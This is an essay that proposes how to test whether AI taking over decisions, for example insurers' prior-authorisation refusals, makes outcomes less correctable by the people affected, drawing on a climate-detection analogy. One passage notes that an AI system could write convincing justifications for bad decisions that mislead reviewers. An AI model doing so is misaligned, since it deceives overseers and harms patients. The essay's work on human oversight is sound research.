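The claim is that where AI takes over more decisions, outcomes respond less to the people affected. This is narrower than gradual disempowerment, which also covers wages, culture and elections. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because they need human work, an insurer that no longer needs people to make its decisions should become less responsive to its customers. Researchers can check whether it does.

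### Choosing an indicator

Sienicki and Sienicki count the practical ability to challenge decisions as part of human influence, so one possible indicator is how often appeals succeed. This rate is already available for Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers cover mainly older people. Doctors need the insurer's approval before providing certain expensive treatments, a requirement known as prior authorisation, and patients can appeal against a refusal. According to KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 83.2 percent of appeals succeeded in 2022. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives a figure of 80.7 percent for 2024.

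That looks like a small loss of influence, but patients also appealed more often, against 7.5 percent of refusals in 2019 and 11.5 percent in 2024. Multiplying the share of refusals appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded shows that patients reversed about 6 percent of all refusals in 2019 and 9 percent in 2024, which looks like a gain. Neither measure shows how many refusals were wrong.

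A better indicator would be the correction rate, meaning the share of wrong refusals that people get changed within a year by appealing or complaining. Each year, independent reviewers would read a random sample of refusals from every sector, including ones nobody appealed, without knowing whether AI had made the decision. They would judge which refusals were wrong and check how many of those the organisation had corrected. To keep their standards from drifting, they would also re-read some files from before 2022.

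Suppose the correction rate is 40 percent and the reviewers find 150 wrong refusals in a sector each year. Chance alone would then make the yearly figure vary by √(0.4 × 0.6/150), or 4 percentage points. If a fifth of refusals are wrong, the reviewers have to read 750 files per sector to find 150 wrong ones. With 20 sectors, that is 15,000 files a year.

### The predicted pattern and its rivals

The exposure series would record, for each sector, the share of first decisions that AI makes without a person examining the case. Ordinary adoption figures do not show this share. A bill in the US Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

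The researchers would publish their prediction before looking at any data from after 2022. They would predict that the correction rate will fall by 1 point a year in the ten sectors that use AI most, relative to the ten that use it least. The fall should begin after each sector adopts AI and be larger where AI makes more of the decisions. It should not appear in decisions that AI does not handle, such as those the law reserves for people.

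Other causes could also lower the correction rate.

| Cause | Exposed sectors | Unexposed sectors | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes organisations less responsive | Falls after adoption | Little change | Decisions that AI does not handle show no change |
| Budget cuts | Falls | Falls | Follows budgets and affects all kinds of decisions |
| New appeal rules | Jumps up or down | Jumps where the rules apply | Happens when the rules take effect |
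| AI removes the obvious mistakes | Falls after adoption | Little change | The rate for clear mistakes stays the same |
| Firms that are cutting costs also adopt AI | Falls, perhaps before adoption | Little change | Falls as much in cost-cutting firms without AI |

The last two are the hardest to rule out. If AI eliminates simple errors, the remaining wrong refusals will be borderline cases that are harder to overturn, so the correction rate will fall even though people have lost no influence. Reviewers would therefore have to grade how clear each mistake was. To rule out cost-cutting, researchers need a comparison group of firms that cut costs without using AI, and there may be few of them.

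A pilot in traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself, has produced the kind of comparison this test needs. In January 2026 the government began to require prior authorisation for selected treatments in six states. It hired technology companies to review the requests and encouraged them to use AI. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises Neprash and Barnett's study of the first six months. Relative to other states, use of steroid injections into the spine, one of the targeted treatments, fell by about 15 percent, and use of other targeted treatments fell by about 20 percent. Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

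The study still cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorisation, because both arrived together. The payment terms are another possible cause of refusals. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, although they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Human reviewers working under the same contract might also refuse many requests. To isolate the effect of AI, the government would need states where people made the decisions under the same rules and contracts.

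### How long the test would take

Suppose the correction rate in each sector has independent yearly noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. Averaging ten sectors reduces this to 4/√10, or 1.26 points. The gap between the two groups contains the noise of both averages, so its standard deviation is √(1.26² + 1.26²), or 1.79 points.

The standard error of a trend depends on this noise and on the length of the record, as in the formula for temperature trends. After five years it is 1.79/√10, or 0.57 points a year, so a trend of 1 point a year in the gap is 1.8 standard errors from zero. After six years the standard error is 1.79/√17.5, or 0.43 points a year, so the same trend is 2.3 standard errors from zero and passes the threshold of 1.96.

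Sectors in the same group probably share some noise, because a recession or a court ruling can affect several of them at once. If the noise in any two sectors of a group has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of a ten-sector average is 16/10 × (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 5.92, instead of 1.6. The gap's standard deviation rises to 3.44 points, and the trend takes nine years to pass the threshold.

| | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.3 within each group |
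|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Years until a trend of 1 point a year passes 1.96 standard errors | 6 | 9 |
| Years for an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 7 | 11 |

Noise that affects both groups equally cancels when researchers subtract one group from the other. With a correlation of 0.3 among all 20 sectors, the trend would pass the threshold after only five years. Researchers should therefore choose unexposed sectors that react to recessions and new laws in much the same way as the exposed ones.

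More data would help only modestly. With independent noise, 40 sectors in each group would shorten the wait for detection from six years to four. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, even 1,000 sectors in each would shorten it only from nine years to eight, because averaging does not remove shared noise. Monthly figures would help show whether the decline began before or after adoption but would hardly speed up detection. If the noise is independent from month to month, the trend after five years is still 1.8 standard errors.

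Comparing offices within the same sector would help much more. Suppose each of the ten exposed sectors has one office that adopts AI and a similar office that does not. If each office's noise is 4 points and is correlated at 0.8 between the two, most of the noise cancels in the comparison, and the trend passes the threshold after four years. But single offices handle fewer cases than whole sectors, so reviewers would have to read a larger share of each office's files to keep the noise that low.

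The length of the baseline also affects how long it takes to detect a change. If the gap was already widening before AI arrived, researchers have to subtract the earlier trend. With a five-year baseline and independent noise, that earlier trend has a standard error of 0.57 points a year. If researchers fitted separate lines to the two periods, a change in trend of 1 point a year could therefore never pass the threshold, however long the later record became. With a ten-year baseline, they could detect it after six years. The Medicare Advantage appeals data begin in 2019, which leaves three years before 2022, and the pandemic disrupted at least one of them.

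A baseline also lets researchers measure the size of the noise. If they had to estimate it from the same six yearly gaps they were testing, the threshold would rise from 1.96 to about 2.8 standard errors, and they would need a seventh year of data.

### What would count against the claim

The researchers have to decide in advance what the smallest important effect would be, so that they can tell a lack of effect from a lack of data. For example, they might choose a decline of 0.5 percentage points a year, which would lower the correction rate from 40 to 35 percent in a decade.

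Suppose researchers estimate after five years that the gap is widening by 0.3 points a year. If the noise is independent, the 95 percent interval is −0.8 to 1.4. That includes both zero and the full predicted effect, so they have too little data to tell which is right. If the estimate after nine years is zero, the interval is about −0.45 to 0.45, which excludes a decline of 0.5 points a year and is evidence against the claim. If the noise has a correlation of 0.3 within each group, excluding such a decline would take 13 years. Ruling out an important effect can therefore take longer than detecting the predicted one.

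Some results would count against the claim even if the gap did widen:

- The decline began before the sectors adopted AI.
- Decisions that AI does not handle declined just as much.
- The decline was no larger where AI made 80 percent of decisions than where it made 40 percent.
- The correction rate for clear mistakes did not change.

The researchers should also decide in advance when they will run the test. If they tested every year and stopped as soon as the trend passed 1.96 standard errors, they would report a false trend much more than 5 percent of the time.

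A negative result would refute the claim about appeals in these sectors. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis could reply that people are losing influence in other ways, or that the unexposed sectors are losing it too. Researchers can test the second reply by also comparing the unexposed sectors with their own baseline. To keep the first from becoming an excuse, supporters should say before the result is known which other indicators they consider important. If people keep their influence on all of these indicators while AI use grows, each result should make the hypothesis less credible.

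### Does the climate method carry over to society?

Climate scientists could predict the effect of carbon dioxide from physics. The National Research Council's Charney report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would add about 4 watts per square metre of heating, correct to within 25 percent, and scientists had checked the underlying calculations against laboratory measurements. Researchers studying gradual disempowerment have no comparable equation to predict how far the correction rate should fall when AI makes another 10 percent of the decisions.

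Researchers can still test predictions about direction, timing and which sectors should change most, just as medical researchers can test a drug before they know exactly how it works. But they cannot check the size of the change against a prediction. If the gap widens by 0.3 points a year, they cannot say whether AI should cause that much, so they would find it harder than climate scientists do to notice a rival cause they had missed. Attribution would therefore depend heavily on the comparison groups.

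Society's noise is also not stationary, meaning its size and rhythm change over time. In Medicare Advantage, requests for approval per member fell from 1.7 in 2019 to 1.4 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and took until 2022 to recover. If the noise in the worked test doubled after 2022, the trend would take nine years to pass the threshold instead of six. Researchers who still assumed the old noise level would also report many false trends.

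They can reduce this problem by measuring noise in the same years as the signal. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 sectors into two groups of ten. They could calculate how quickly the gap widens under each division and count how many divisions widen it at least as fast as the real one. If fewer than 5 percent do, chance is an unlikely explanation, even if those years were unusually turbulent. This procedure serves as a control run, but it assumes that, without AI, the exposed sectors would have behaved like the others.

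People may also react to the published results, as Jedlička's critique implies. In 2025, for example, Massachusetts made insurers submit detailed data on prior authorisation, and it later banned them from requiring prior authorisation for many treatments. If something similar happened during the test, the correction rate might recover and hide the effect of AI.

Researchers can record the date of each new rule and analyse the years before it separately. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be hard to reverse, so if people notice a decline and reverse it, that counts against the hypothesis. It would be much weaker evidence if the new rule only improved the published number.

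Organisations might also manipulate the indicator. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal against 500 of those refusals, and 400 appeals succeed. The insurer then makes the appeal form so long that only 200 of the next 1,000 wrongly refused patients finish it, and 180 of them succeed. The success rate of appeals rises from 80 to 90 percent, but the correction rate falls from 40 to 18 percent. Sampling from all refusals, including those nobody appealed, detects this manipulation but not every kind. The reviewers still rely on files that the insurer wrote, and an AI system could write a convincing justification for a bad decision.

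Arms inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how they told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. For insurance decisions, the closest equivalent is evidence the insurer does not control, such as hospital records or interviews with patients.

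The most serious objection is that people might keep their influence for years and then lose it suddenly when a threshold is crossed. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measures that might give earlier warning: which groups, or "coalitions", can decide an outcome, how small such a group can be, and how many of its members are people.

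On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible three-member majorities, all of them human. If AI systems take two seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human. The board's decisions may not have changed, because the three people can still outvote the systems when they agree. If AI takes a third seat, the two remaining people need the support of at least one system to win. Someone who tracked the possible majorities would see a large change after the first two seats, even if the decisions stayed the same until the third.

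Real organisations rarely have such clear voting rules, so these measures would be harder to apply to an insurer. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. An insurer could switch off its AI for a week each year and record how many cases its staff decide correctly. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests tracking how often people override AI, and predicts that overrides will become rarer in organisations that make AI easier to use without strengthening human authority over it. Fewer overrides could also mean the AI has improved, so researchers would also need to plant errors and check whether people override them.

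If human influence can collapse without any earlier change in outcomes, voting power, staff skills or overrides, no monitoring will detect the collapse in advance. But then the process would not be gradual in any way that people could observe, and those who predict it would have to explain why.

### Finding out too late

Even if the test works perfectly, its result may come after the damage has become hard to undo. The Charney report warned of this for the climate, because the oceans might delay noticeable warming until an appreciable change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, whose board oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Earlier studies had assumed that heat quickly entered only a surface layer about 70 metres deep and reached deeper water very slowly. The Charney panel thought the deeper water might absorb much more heat than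 scientists had believed, delaying the warming by decades.

In 1982 a second panel, chaired by the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky, estimated the length of the delay. Smagorinsky reprints its conclusions in *Effects on Climate*. The atmosphere and the surface layer together would respond with a time constant of 2 to 3 years, the time they need to complete about 63 percent of their warming. Including the upper 500 metres of ocean would raise the time constant to 20 to 30 years. If carbon dioxide jumped to a new level and stayed there, 98 percent of the eventual warming would happen within a decade with a time constant of 2.5 years. With a time constant of 25 years, only 33 percent would happen in that decade, and the rest would follow even if the level never rose again.

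Human skills could delay the effects of AI in the same way. An insurer that automates its decisions still employs people who learned to judge claims by hand, and they can correct the system's mistakes until they retire. Suppose automation will eventually lower the correction rate by 30 percentage points, with a time constant of 25 years. After nine years, the rate will have fallen by about 9 points, which could look much the same on a graph as a decline that was going to stop there. Researchers running the nine-year version of the test would therefore detect the decline without knowing whether they had seen most of it or less than a third.

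This is a good reason to take some precautions before detection. Suppose an insurer could keep a reserve of trained reviewers for 1 percent of its budget each year, and rebuilding the skill after losing it would cost three years' budget. Keeping the reserve for nine years would cost 9 percent of one year's budget, which is worthwhile if the chance of otherwise having to rebuild is above 3 percent (9/300). The case is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and for those that also produce data, such as the yearly week without AI.

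The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is human extinction, even a one-in-a-million chance seems to support measures with severe downsides. People could make that argument about many dangers, including ones that require opposite policies. For example, banning AI in hospitals might preserve human control but lose the lives that AI would have saved. The possibility of late detection therefore makes precautions more valuable against a threat that people already have reason to believe in, but it is not evidence that the threat exists.

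The Charney panel had such evidence before anyone had detected the warming. It had a calculation of the heating and several climate models. The more realistic models predicted 2 to 3.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and none predicted negligible warming. The panel had also searched for effects that might cancel the warming and found none strong enough. Research on gradual disempowerment has plausible mechanisms but nothing comparable to these calculations, and Jedlička argues that researchers have not looked hard enough for effects that would cancel the loss of influence.

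The panel's claim about delay was testable too. If heat was entering the deeper ocean, scientists could look for it there. They could also estimate how fast water mixed downwards by tracking radioactive material from nuclear weapons tests. Anyone who argues that the effects of AI are real but delayed should likewise say where those effects are building up. If staff are supposedly losing their skills, researchers can test those skills now. If new reviewers judge claims as well without AI as their predecessors did, the argument for a hidden loss becomes much weaker.

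### What researchers need first

The test depends on records that organisations often keep private. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government to obtain the roughly 1,000 pages on the Medicare pilot that it released with *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). The employer-funded health plans that cover most American workers with job-based insurance publish no data on prior authorisation. Researchers would need a legal right to sample case files, with protection for patients' privacy, and access to logs that show which decisions AI made.

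They also need definitions that stay the same. KFF found that 67 percent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2025, compared with 80.7 percent the year before, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, and KFF had to weight those insurers by membership because they did not have to publish the number of appeals. Weighting by membership gives more influence to companies such as Kaiser Permanente, where patients appealed only 1.6 percent of refusals in 2024 and 40 percent of appeals succeeded in 2025. Some of the drop of nearly 14 points may be real, but the published percentages are not enough to tell how much.

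Even a fixed formula can give misleading results if the cases change. Some insurers exempt doctors from seeking approval if their requests are nearly always approved. The approval rate for the remaining requests then falls, although no patient's treatment has changed. When a definition has to change, organisations should report the old and new versions side by side for several years so that researchers can measure the difference.

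Funding has to last at least as long as the test. A five-year project would end when the predicted trend was only 1.8 standard errors if the noise were independent, or 0.9 if it had a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The researchers would probably report no significant effect, and readers might take this as evidence that there was none. The Medicare pilot runs until December 2031, according to USC Schaeffer, a health policy centre at the University of Southern California. Its six years would be just long enough if the noise were independent. Agencies saw even Keeling's measurements as routine work, and yearly checks of insurance files would be at least as hard to fund.

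Researchers most urgently need the case files from before 2022, which they cannot recreate once organisations have deleted them. Without those files, they would have no direct record of how often people got wrong decisions corrected before AI. They can start measuring AI use and testing staff at any time, though they lose information by waiting.
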